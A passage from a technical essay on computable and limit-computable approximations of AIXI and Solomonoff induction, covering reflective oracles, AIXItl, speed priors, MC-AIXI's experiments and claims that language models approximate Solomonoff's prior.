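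The oracle avoids the usual paradox by randomizing its answer. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returned yes 80% of the time, T would output 1 only 20% of the time, so the oracle should always have returned no. The only consistent behaviour is to return yes exactly half the time, which makes T output 1 exactly half the time.

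If a machine might run forever without producing an output, the oracle also divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find that probability to within 1/1000 by asking the oracle ten questions that each halve the remaining range. With the oracle, every machine therefore defines a proper probability distribution, and the best predictor for these distributions belongs to the same class.

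Kusum uses this closure to prove a learning guarantee that doesn't always hold for the plain Solomonoff prior. In one example, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the prior, without rescaling, can fail to learn this pattern. With a reflective oracle, one can define a hypothesis that predicts each even bit from the bit before it and copies the predictor's own probabilities for the odd bits. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class, so if it takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor loses at most about 100 bits in total on the even positions, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

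Leike and colleagues applied the oracle to games. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs over the class. An optimal agent may explore too little to learn an unknown game, so their main theorem concerns Thompson sampling. In this method, an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, in any computable game the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response converges to 1. Wyeth and colleagues extended the work to ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games, the case Kalai and Lehrer had posed. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future approach the equilibrium, in which both choose at random.

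#### What approximability proves here

The 2016 and 2025 abstracts both claim that the solution can be approximated "arbitrarily closely". The claim rests on a theorem by Leike and colleagues that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The original proof that such an oracle exists was non-constructive, and Wyeth and colleagues remark that it had seemed the oracle might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

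The proof describes a search program. At stage k, the program has a table of answers to the first k questions on a fixed list, with each answer rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It can check a table for consistency by running the machines in those questions for k steps. It then looks for a consistent table for stage k + 1 that agrees with the current one up to rounding, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program makes only finitely many substantial revisions to any given answer, and the answers converge.

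Stage 10 has about 10^30 possible tables, and stage 100 has about 10^3010. The search needn't visit them all, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how many it visits. The program doesn't answer the millionth question until at least stage one million. A table may also pass every check for a long time before the program finds that it can't be extended. Leike and colleagues note that reflective oracles are uncomputable, so there is no general way to compute how long to wait for an answer.

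The theorem about play concerns agents that consult the finished oracle. An agent that uses the table from a fixed stage has a computable strategy, and an opponent with enough time to run that strategy can exploit it in matching pennies. The theorem doesn't establish that two agents with unfinished tables would play close to an equilibrium. Even with the finished oracle, the players approach equilibrium only in the limit of a long game, and the theorem gives no rate. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles so that their embedded agents can predict one another consistently, and their guarantee also depends on the finished oracle.

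A further assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and for a machine that never outputs anything, one may act as if the output were always 0 and another as if it were always 1. Two companies could therefore run programs that converge to different reflective oracles. More computing power wouldn't remove this disagreement, just as it needn't remove the one between Neth's two predictors.

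Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to accept for one agent that uses the oracle to predict its own future choices, because it can consult the same oracle about itself and its environment.

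## Computable versions of AIXI, runnable and not

A limit-computable agent is hard to use because nobody can tell when its guesses have settled. A computable agent doesn't have this problem, and researchers have proposed computable versions of AIXI since the theory began. Hutter's AIXItl would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a single action, even with small settings, while MC-AIXI, the game-playing program by Veness and colleagues, ran on a workstation in 2010. Both are computable (Δ1), so the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't distinguish them.

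### AIXItl's search through short programs

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter notes that a program's outputs can converge to AIXI's actions, but too slowly for direct practical use. He therefore limits programs to a length of l bits and t steps per cycle, and looks for an agent at least as good as any program within those limits.

In Hutter's first attempt, the agent mixes only environments whose programs have at most l bits and produce output within t steps, and then plans by expectimax. This takes about 2^l times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known environment. Hutter rejects the idea because beating brute-force planners isn't worth much. In chess, the agent would play better than any brute-force search that takes t steps, but with a reasonable t such a search plays very badly.

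AIXItl limits the agent's own programs instead. In every cycle it runs all candidate programs of at most l bits for t steps each. Each program prints an action and a claim, which is its estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. A program could be chosen every time by printing a huge claim, so AIXItl admits only programs formally proven never to claim more, after any history, than their true expected reward under the universal mixture ξ.

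Programs with such proofs exist because one can approximate the value from below. Hutter drops the denominator of AIXI's value, which is the same for all programs after a given history and so doesn't affect their ranking. What remains is lower semicomputable, so a program can raise a lower bound for any number of steps, stop, and print the bound as its claim. The claim can't be too high, and it approaches the best achievable value as the number of steps grows.

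The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Go through every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a third limit. Check whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value, and keep the programs that pass.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for t steps on the history so far. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its claim to 0.
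4. Take the action with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Hutter had already described the search over all programs of length l in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. He proved that after every history AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that satisfies all three limits. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes the agent as superior to any other with the same limits on time and length, but omits the condition about proofs.

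The condition matters because the theorem ranks programs by the reward one can prove they would earn, which may be much less than they would actually earn. Suppose program A would earn 0.9 but one can prove only 0.1, while program B would earn 0.3 and one can prove all of it. AIXItl follows B because its provable reward is higher. Hutter acknowledges that a good program may have no short proof of its value, or no proof at all. He also notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program started, which is difficult in a game like chess.

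### What AIXItl costs

Running 2^l programs for t steps each takes on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle. With t = 10^6 and l = 100, that is about 10^36 steps. A machine that runs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. The table shows the time per cycle on the same machine for different values of l, with t fixed at 10^6.

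| Program length l | Steps per cycle | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10^18 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 10^24 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 10^30 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, so even the last row covers only tiny programs. A machine twice as fast can handle programs one bit longer in the same time.

These figures leave out the search for proofs. The search runs once, before the first cycle, and takes on the order of l_P²·2^(l_P) steps. A proof about a program has to describe that program, so l_P is normally much larger than l. With l_P = 1,000, the search takes about 10^307 steps, so an agent with l = 40 and proofs of that length would not reach its first one-second cycle in any practical amount of time. Hutter writes that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

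Hutter uses encryption to show how little the theory of AIXI has to do with computing time. Suppose an agent receives a message encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large primes. The rule for decrypting the message, which is to factor the key and apply a standard formula, has a short description, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But factoring a large key takes far too long on any ordinary computer. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its set-up, although Hutter adds that no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

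In theory, the factor 2^l can be avoided. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* describes a method that starts with a slow program for a problem and searches for proofs that other programs compute the same answers within some time bound. At each moment it runs the program with the best bound proved so far. It doesn't have to run every short program on every input, but it searches for proofs in order of length, so it reaches a 1,000-bit proof only after about 2^1000 shorter strings. The method replaces a factor that multiplied the computation time of every cycle with a one-time search that is just as infeasible.

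### Priors that charge for running time

One can also make the predictor computable by giving less weight to slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002, which he called the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant:

S(x) = ∑ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to print x. Solomonoff's prior M has the same form without the division by t. Suppose an 8-bit program needs a billion steps to print a string, and a 20-bit program needs a thousand. Under M, the 8-bit program has 4,096 times as much weight. Under S, the 20-bit program has about 240 times as much.

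The division also gives the error bound that M lacks. Programs that need more than T steps to print x contribute at most 1/T to S(x) in total. Running all programs for 1,000 steps therefore gives S(x) to within 1/1000, so S is computable.

But predictions require much greater accuracy. A given string of 30 random-looking bits has a probability of around one in a billion or less, so an error of 1/1000 is useless, and T has to be well over a billion. A program that runs for T steps may read up to T bits, so there are up to 2^T programs to try. The required T grows exponentially with the length of the string, and the number of programs grows exponentially with T, so the known method takes doubly exponential time. Schmidhuber's own prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to replacing 2^(−|p|) with 2^(−2|p|). Long programs then contribute so little that one can ignore them, and exponential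 time is enough.

Filan and colleagues proved that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Putnam's construction is one way to see why. If a predictor based on S ran in polynomial time, Putnam's sequence for it would also be computable in polynomial time. But the predictor makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time, and it would get every bit of Putnam's sequence wrong.

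The main result in favour of speed priors is that a predictor based on either one makes at most on the order of log n errors over n bits, as long as some program can print the sequence in polynomial time. Solomonoff's exact predictor makes a bounded number of errors on any computable sequence. On sequences that can be printed in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time to compute, while the variant takes exponential time. If the data contain randomness, the variant's expected extra loss is at most on the order of √(n log n), but in 2016 it was an open question whether Schmidhuber's prior predicts such data well. Filan and colleagues describe their algorithms as "impractical-seeming". An agent would also have to plan, and speed priors don't reduce the computation that planning takes.

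### Learning with context trees

MC-AIXI keeps much less of AIXI than AIXItl does, but it needs far less computation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) replaces both halves of AIXI, using context tree weighting instead of the mixture over all environments and Monte Carlo tree search instead of expectimax.

The program writes every action, observation and reward as bits, so its history is one long binary string. It predicts each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits, and the number of bits that matter can vary. For example, the last bit may be enough if it is a 1, while the bit before it may also matter if it is a 0. A prediction suffix tree represents this kind of rule. Each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to a sequence of recent bits, called a context, and the leaf holds the probability that the next bit is a 1.

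The program estimates the probability at a leaf by counting. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones, the estimate is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

After one 0 and three 1s, for example, the estimate is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

The right tree isn't known in advance, so the program mixes all trees up to a maximum depth D. A tree's weight is 2^(−c), where c is the length of a code that describes its shape. Small trees therefore start with more weight, just as environments with short programs do in ξ. There are 677 trees of depth at most 4, but about 10^181 of depth at most 10, so the program can't go through them one by one.

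Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes the whole mixture exactly. It keeps one full tree with counts at every node, and for each node it computes

The probability P that a node assigns to the data is the average of the probability given by the node's own counts and the product of its two children's values of P.

The first term covers the trees in which this node is a leaf, and the second covers those in which it has children. Nodes at the maximum depth have no children, so their P comes from the counts alone. The value at the root is the probability the mixture assigns to all the data. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes along one path, however many trees the mixture contains.

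Suppose the data are 010101010 and D = 1. The first bit serves only as context. The other eight consist of four 1s, each after a 0, and four 0s, each after a 1. A tree that ignores the previous bit uses only these totals and gives the eight bits a probability of about 0.001. A tree that uses the previous bit gives them about 0.075. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has about 98.6% of it. The mixture gives a probability of about 0.89 that the next bit is a 1.

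Two changes adapt the method to an agent. The program includes its own actions in the context but doesn't predict them, since it chooses them. It also keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so it can treat the bits of an observation differently from those of a reward.

Every tree in the mixture always produces a next percept, so the mixture, unlike ξ, loses no probability mass, and a program can compute it exactly.

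### Planning with sampled futures

The program then has to choose actions using this mixture, but exact expectimax is too slow. The largest test, a version of Pac-Man, has 4 actions and 2^16 possible observations per cycle, so a search four cycles deep has about 5 × 10^21 branches, even without counting different rewards.

MC-AIXI's planner, ρUCT, samples futures much as POMCP does, but it draws the simulated percepts from the learned mixture instead of a given simulator. It stores sampled histories in a search tree. Each simulation moves down this tree from the current history, taking the action with the highest score at each step. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, ρUCT adds that history and finishes with a rollout, choosing actions at random until the horizon. It then updates the average rewards along the path.

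An action's score is

(average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the history, n is the number of times the action was tried there, and C is a constant. Suppose C = 0.5, action α has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials, and action β has averaged 0.5 over 10. Their scores are about 0.71 and 0.84, so the next simulation tries β, because ten trials are weak evidence that it is worse.

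During each simulation, the program updates the context trees with the simulated percepts, then reverses the updates afterwards. An action that reveals something useful therefore gets credit for it if the benefit arrives within the horizon. When the search time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average simulated return.

Veness and colleagues showed that the planner's estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the given model and horizon as the number of simulations grows.

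In the Pac-Man test, each simulation predicts 24 bits in each of four cycles, updating about a hundred tree nodes per bit. With 500 simulations, a decision takes about five million node updates, plus as many to reverse them. AIXItl with l = 100 needs about 10^36 steps per decision.

### What MC-AIXI achieved

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems, most of them standard exercises for agents that can't observe their whole environment. Each agent first learned with an exploratory policy. The researchers then switched exploration off and measured the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles.

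Tiger has the same form as the robot's choice between two doors, with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. Listening, again right 85% of the time, gives a reward of −1. Opening the door to the gold gives 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives −100. In Extended Tiger, the agent has to sit to listen and stand to open a door, and the gold gives 30. Other tasks included mazes in which the observations give little or no information about the agent's position, noughts and crosses (TicTacToe) against a random opponent, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck.

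The table lists the resources MC-AIXI needed to come close to the best possible performance on the eight smaller problems, and its average rewards. The last column is for a simpler planner that used the same learned model and number of simulations, but averaged random continuations of each action without building a tree.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | MC-AIXI's reward | Simpler planner's reward |
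|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
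| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In two of the games, MC-AIXI's average score was the best possible against its opponent. In Kuhn poker, the best average is 1/18, or about 0.056 per round. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 0.25. The opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock, so the best reply is to play scissors until rock wins, and then paper. Scissors breaks even on average against random play and loses to rock a third of the time, so the opponent repeats rock in a quarter of all rounds, and paper wins each of them.

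The simpler planner did about as well on most of the problems. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of modest tests, where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. It did worse on Extended Tiger, where an agent that plays at random after standing up soon opens the wrong door, so a planner that relies on random play undervalues standing. The simpler planner scored −0.97, about what an agent gets by listening forever.

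Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with U-Tree, a 1996 method that splits its history into states whenever a statistical test finds a difference in future reward, and Active-LZ, which bases its predictions on a data-compression scheme. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on every problem where they were compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't run TicTacToe in reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. No reference implementation of U-Tree was public, so the researchers wrote their own and tuned it for each problem.

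"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also tests its agent on Pac-Man, to see how it scales. The maze has 17 × 17 cells and four ghosts, and the game has about 10^60 states. The agent sees only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and hints of food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score improved with more experience and with more simulations. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. The best possible score is unknown, so we can't tell how far the agent fell short of it.

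The MC-AIXI tests ran on a machine with eight 2.53 GHz cores. The results were good for a general learning agent in 2010, but the tests were small even then, and they don't show how MC-AIXI would compare with later methods.

### Later agents

Random rollouts are a poor guide to what a competent player would do next, so Veness and colleagues also tried choosing rollout actions with a second context-tree predictor that learned to imitate the planner's choices. This significantly improved the agent in the cheese maze, and they report similar effects elsewhere.

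*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent built around self-prediction, as a way to approximate AIXI's policy through learning, without an exhaustive search. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies, gives more weight to those that predict its own actions well, and uses the mixture to improve its estimates of what each action is worth. Under suitable assumptions, it converges to the same value as AIXI. Self-AIXI avoids the search over futures but still uses a mixture over environments, so a version that learns every computable environment still could not be run.

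*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, a model-free agent, which learns what its actions are worth without first learning to predict the whole environment. The paper includes experiments with a computable version that runs, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting as MC-AIXI does. AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI in every experiment, under a restricted computing budget.

However, MC-AIXI learned for 5,000 cycles and AIQI-CTW for 100,000. An agent that doesn't simulate futures can learn for many more cycles with the same amount of computation. That is an advantage when experience is easy to get, as it is in a simulated game. The experiments don't show which agent would do better where experience is hard to get, for example on a physical robot. Both agents learn with context trees, so they share the weaknesses of such trees.

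Other researchers build in the agent's limits from the start. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, model an agent as a machine inside the environment, so it always has less capacity than its surroundings. They contrast this with AIXI, which has no such constraint but isn't computable. Their agent seeks complex behaviour that it can still predict from its past experience, and doesn't approximate AIXI. It falls short of the best score if it ever stops learning.

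### Why MC-AIXI isn't an early stage of AIXI

As the number of simulations grows, MC-AIXI approaches the best plan for a mixture of context trees over the next few cycles. It is therefore not an early stage of the limit procedure for AIXI, and a faster computer would not make it converge to AIXI.

A binary sequence with a 1 at every thousandth position and 0s everywhere else shows the difference. A short program prints it, so Solomonoff's exact predictor makes only a few errors on it, however long it runs. A context tree of depth 96 sees only the last 96 bits. These are all 0s before each 1, but also before 903 of the 0s in each block of a thousand. The tree therefore learns to give a 1 a probability of about 1/904 at all of these positions, and it loses almost ten bits every time a 1 appears. More data and computation don't help at this depth. A much deeper tree would learn this sequence,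 but no fixed depth is enough if the gaps between the 1s keep growing.

The horizon causes a similar problem. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 in each of the next four cycles and nothing after that, while action β gives 0.5 in every cycle forever. With a horizon of four cycles, as in the Pac-Man test, α is worth 4 and β is worth 2, so MC-AIXI takes α. An agent with the same knowledge and a discount factor of 0.99 values α at about 3.9 and β at 50. Running more simulations only makes MC-AIXI choose α more reliably. Its horizons in the tests ranged from 2 cycles in Kuhn poker to 12 on the grid.

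A short horizon also gives the agent too little reason to explore, because the benefits of new information often arrive after the horizon ends. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions during learning, nearly always at first, then less and less often. AIXI's definition contains no such rule. Veness and colleagues call the full Bayesian solution computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small.

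For the same reasons, one can't predict MC-AIXI's performance from its connection to AIXI. Its performance depends on whether context trees suit the problem. In the Pac-Man test, each cycle takes 26 bits of history, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. The agent can't use a map of the maze or remember where it was ten moves ago, which may be why it became erratic in empty corridors. In TicTacToe, the observation shows the whole board, so a short memory is enough. Veness and colleagues write that the agent couldn't cope with real images or audio.

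MC-AIXI's mathematical guarantee is a bound on the total error of its mixture of models. The bound depends on a model's weight and on how badly that model fits the environment. If a small context tree describes the environment, the total error grows only logarithmically with time, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. If no tree of the allowed depth fits well, the bound guarantees very little. Restricting the models to these trees helps make MC-AIXI runnable, but it loses AIXI's guarantee for every computable environment.

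MC-AIXI computes a different function from AIXI, so its success doesn't show that AIXI is practical. MC-AIXI's scores are evidence that Bayesian mixtures of context trees and sampled planning work well together on small problems, but not that it is feasible to consider all computable environments, since the program doesn't do so. AIXItl is much closer to the original idea, and Hutter expects its behaviour to converge in some sense to AIXI's as all three limits grow. But its computation time doubles with every additional bit of allowed program length, and he thinks that removing this factor of 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

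The 40-billion-year figure for AIXItl applies to one algorithm, so it doesn't show that work based on AIXI is futile. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as an optimality notion, not an algorithm, and claim only that it could motivate the design of a practical algorithm. Their program supports that claim. It keeps the form of AIXI's equation, in which an agent weights models by simplicity and plans against the weighted mixture, but uses a different set of models and a different planning method so that a workstation can do the calculation.

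## What the classification says about trained neural networks

Every neural network in use today is computable (Δ1), like MC-AIXI and AIXItl, so their place in the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't distinguish strong networks from weak ones. Some researchers nevertheless use computability theory to argue that language models approximate Solomonoff induction or that they will always hallucinate.

### A network is a finite function

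A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed afterwards. To produce one token, the model does a known amount of arithmetic on numbers of fixed precision, so the computation halts on every input.

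The model also reads at most a fixed number of tokens, called its context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible inputs. A table could in principle list the output for each one, and anyone with the weights can compute any entry.

Chat programs usually pick the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, but this doesn't change where the model falls in the classification. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, point out that the randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so the prompt and the generator's seed determine the whole output.

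An AI agent is a network in a loop with other software, which lets it save notes to files, run code and read the results. If its memory has no fixed limit, the whole system is no longer a finite function but is still an ordinary program. No general method can predict whether such an agent will ever finish its task, though we can compute what it will have done after a million steps. An agent that revised its answers forever could converge to a limit-computable function, like the program that guesses whether other programs halt. As with that program, its users would have no general way to know when it had converged.

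Training is also a program, which takes data and a seed and returns weights. So a network together with its training procedure, which is the fair thing to compare with AIXI, is also computable.

GPT-4, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a network with random weights that outputs gibberish are all Δ1, although even the first two differ greatly in ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long. The exact ratio is uncertain, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the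 values of recent models by up to 20%. But the gap is far larger than these uncertainties.

### What Turing completeness assumes

Several groups have proved that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A finite function can't do this, so each proof has to drop some limit that real networks have.

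In a proof published in 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic assumed that the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision, which lets a single number serve as unlimited memory. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 stores a list of bits as its binary digits. To add a 1 to the front of the list, the network halves the number and adds 1/2. To read the first bit, it checks whether the number is at least 1/2. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used a similar method in the 1990s for an older type of network. On real hardware, a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so it can hold a list of at most 16 bits.

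Other proofs keep the precision low and give the network unlimited working text. The network must also be able to return to what it wrote. If it sees only the last 1,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next one, it must start repeating itself after at most about 10^4699 tokens, since the same 1,000 tokens always lead to the same continuation. With a tool that moves back and forth along an unlimited file, the network can act as a Turing machine's control unit. The control unit can be small. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with 22 rules, each of the form "in state 2, on reading symbol 5, write symbol 3, move left and go to state 1". A network that reliably follows 22 such rules is Turing complete once it has the file, and so is a person with the same file and a printed list of the rules. Turing completeness therefore requires little of the network itself,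 because the unlimited memory provides most of what is needed.

These proofs also show only that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them, usually by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error a little. Suppose the data are random strings of 100 bits, and the label for each string records whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. A small network with the right weights computes these labels perfectly. But a guess at the subset that is wrong about even one bit predicts the labels no better than chance. The gradient therefore gives almost no information about how to change the weights, and there are 2^100 possible subsets. The difficulty comes from the search method, since one can find the subset from a little over 100 examples by solving linear equations.

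### Wan and Mei's argument

Solomonoff's prior M is lower semicomputable (Σ1) but not computable, so no language model can equal it. A model might still be close to it on the texts that matter. Wan and Mei claim to prove that training a language model approximates M and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's.

Their argument turns the model into a family of programs:

1. Take a text x to which the model gives probability P(x). A standard technique, arithmetic coding, uses the model's predictions to compress x to about −log2 P(x) bits. A text with probability 2^(−300) takes about 300 bits.
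2. Write a program that contains this compressed text, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. The program restores x and then lets the model continue it. The weights are not part of the program, because the reference machine has the model built in.
3. Add up 2^(−length) over these programs, one for each seed. Call the result the surrogate.
4. Every one of these programs also counts towards M(x), so the surrogate is at most M(x). Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises the surrogate towards M(x).

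The last step shows that the surrogate rises, but a rising lower bound may stay far below its target. Suppose a 20-bit program prints x, so that M(x) is at least 2^(−20), and training shortens the compressed text from 300 bits to 200. The surrogate grows by a factor of about 2^100 but is still at least 2^180 times smaller than M(x). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Proving convergence would require showing that all the programs outside the family contribute almost nothing. Zenil and colleagues add that in a later version of the argument, Wan and Mei state as an assumption that the surrogate is close to M.

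The result is also easier to get than it looks, because the model is built into the reference machine. Otherwise, a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would add about 10^11 bits to every program. The theory permits any universal machine, so one could also build in a predictor that gives every token the same probability, and the surrogate would still be a lower bound on M. This is close to Sterkenburg's point that every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine.

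For the next token, Wan and Mei derive

surrogate's prediction ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) × the model's probability, after t tokens.

The factor is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, leaving the model's own prediction. The derivation therefore shows that a surrogate built from the model predicts what the model predicts. The step from the surrogate to M is an approximation with no error bound.

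The factor of about 1/4 per token even counts against that step. After 100 tokens, the surrogate is smaller than the model's own probability for the text by a factor of about 10^60. M(x), by contrast, is always at least a fixed fraction of P(x), because one of M's programs samples from the model. A more efficient code would remove most of the surrogate's loss, but would still leave open how close P is to M.

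Wan and Mei support their theory with an experiment on choosing examples for a prompt. They gave four models ten solved examples of a task such as spam detection, choosing either examples on which the model had been least confident of the right answer or ones on which it had been most confident. The low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, from 76.6% to 90.1% in the best case and from 85.2% to 85.6% in one of the weakest. The finding may be useful, but many theories of learning predict that examples of a learner's mistakes are informative. The experiment also doesn't measure how far any model is from M.

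### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) put Solomonoff's prior more directly into the training data. They ran random programs on universal Turing machines, with limits on length and running time, and trained transformers and other networks to predict the outputs. They concluded that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies.

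Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out why this could work. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, with source ν having probability w(ν). The average log loss of a predictor ρ is then

loss(ρ) = entropy of the mixture ξ + D(ξ‖ρ), where ξ = ∑ w(ν) · ν.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits ρ loses by differing from ξ. It is never negative and is zero only when ρ and ξ agree, so the mixture ξ is the best possible predictor.

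For example, suppose half of the training sequences contain only 0s and the other half are fair coin flips. After three 0s, the probability of another 0 is 17/18. A network with the lowest possible loss must predict this probability, so ordinary training pushes the network toward the predictions that Bayesian updating would give, even though its weights no longer change when it reads a new sequence. If the sequences come from programs and short programs are more likely, training pushes the network toward a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time.

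That version is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it, but it is at least a definite target. Raising the limits moves the target closer to M, provided the designers also enlarge the network and the training succeeds.

The same formula explains why the source of the data matters. Zenil and colleagues stress that a network trained to minimise log loss does best by matching whatever distribution it receives. The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues receive a distribution that weights sources by program length. A language model receives text from the internet, and if its designers filter or reweight that text, the best predictor changes too. The loss itself doesn't favour short programs. Zenil and colleagues argue that one has to show separately that a language model has learned something like Solomonoff induction internally. They don't rule it out, since predicting varied text may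 well reward general methods of inference.

Some researchers look for the preference for short programs in the networks themselves. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who drew a network's weights at random and recorded the functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probabilities roughly following 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures a function's complexity by how far Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression algorithm, can shorten its description. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in calling this bias a stand-in for Solomonoff's, because every predictor prefers what is simple according to some compression scheme.

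Lempel–Ziv is also very different from a search for short programs, because it saves space when parts of a text repeat. The first million binary digits of π contain hardly any useful repetition, so Lempel–Ziv can't shorten them, even though a short program can print them all. A network that prefers texts with a lot of repetition may therefore have no preference for texts that short programs can print.

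### What a claim of approximation needs

The claim "this model approximates Solomonoff induction" is too vague to test unless it specifies how the error is measured, how large the error can be, and which sequences that bound covers.

The last of these can't be "all sequences", because for any network, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the network's predictions eventually stay at least 0.4 away from Solomonoff's.

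Li and Teng show how much the choice of sequences matters. They measure approximation by the divergence in the formula above and assume that D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits. For a source with weight w in the mixture, they prove

total squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w),

where the total runs over the whole infinite sequence, and 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term reflects the mixture's own learning cost, and the second is the price of approximating it. The table gives both terms for η = 0.01, which is a very good approximation by this measure.

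| Weight of the source | log2(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2^(−10) | 10 | 10 |
| 2^(−20) | 20 | 10,486 |
| 2^(−30) | 30 | 10.7 million |

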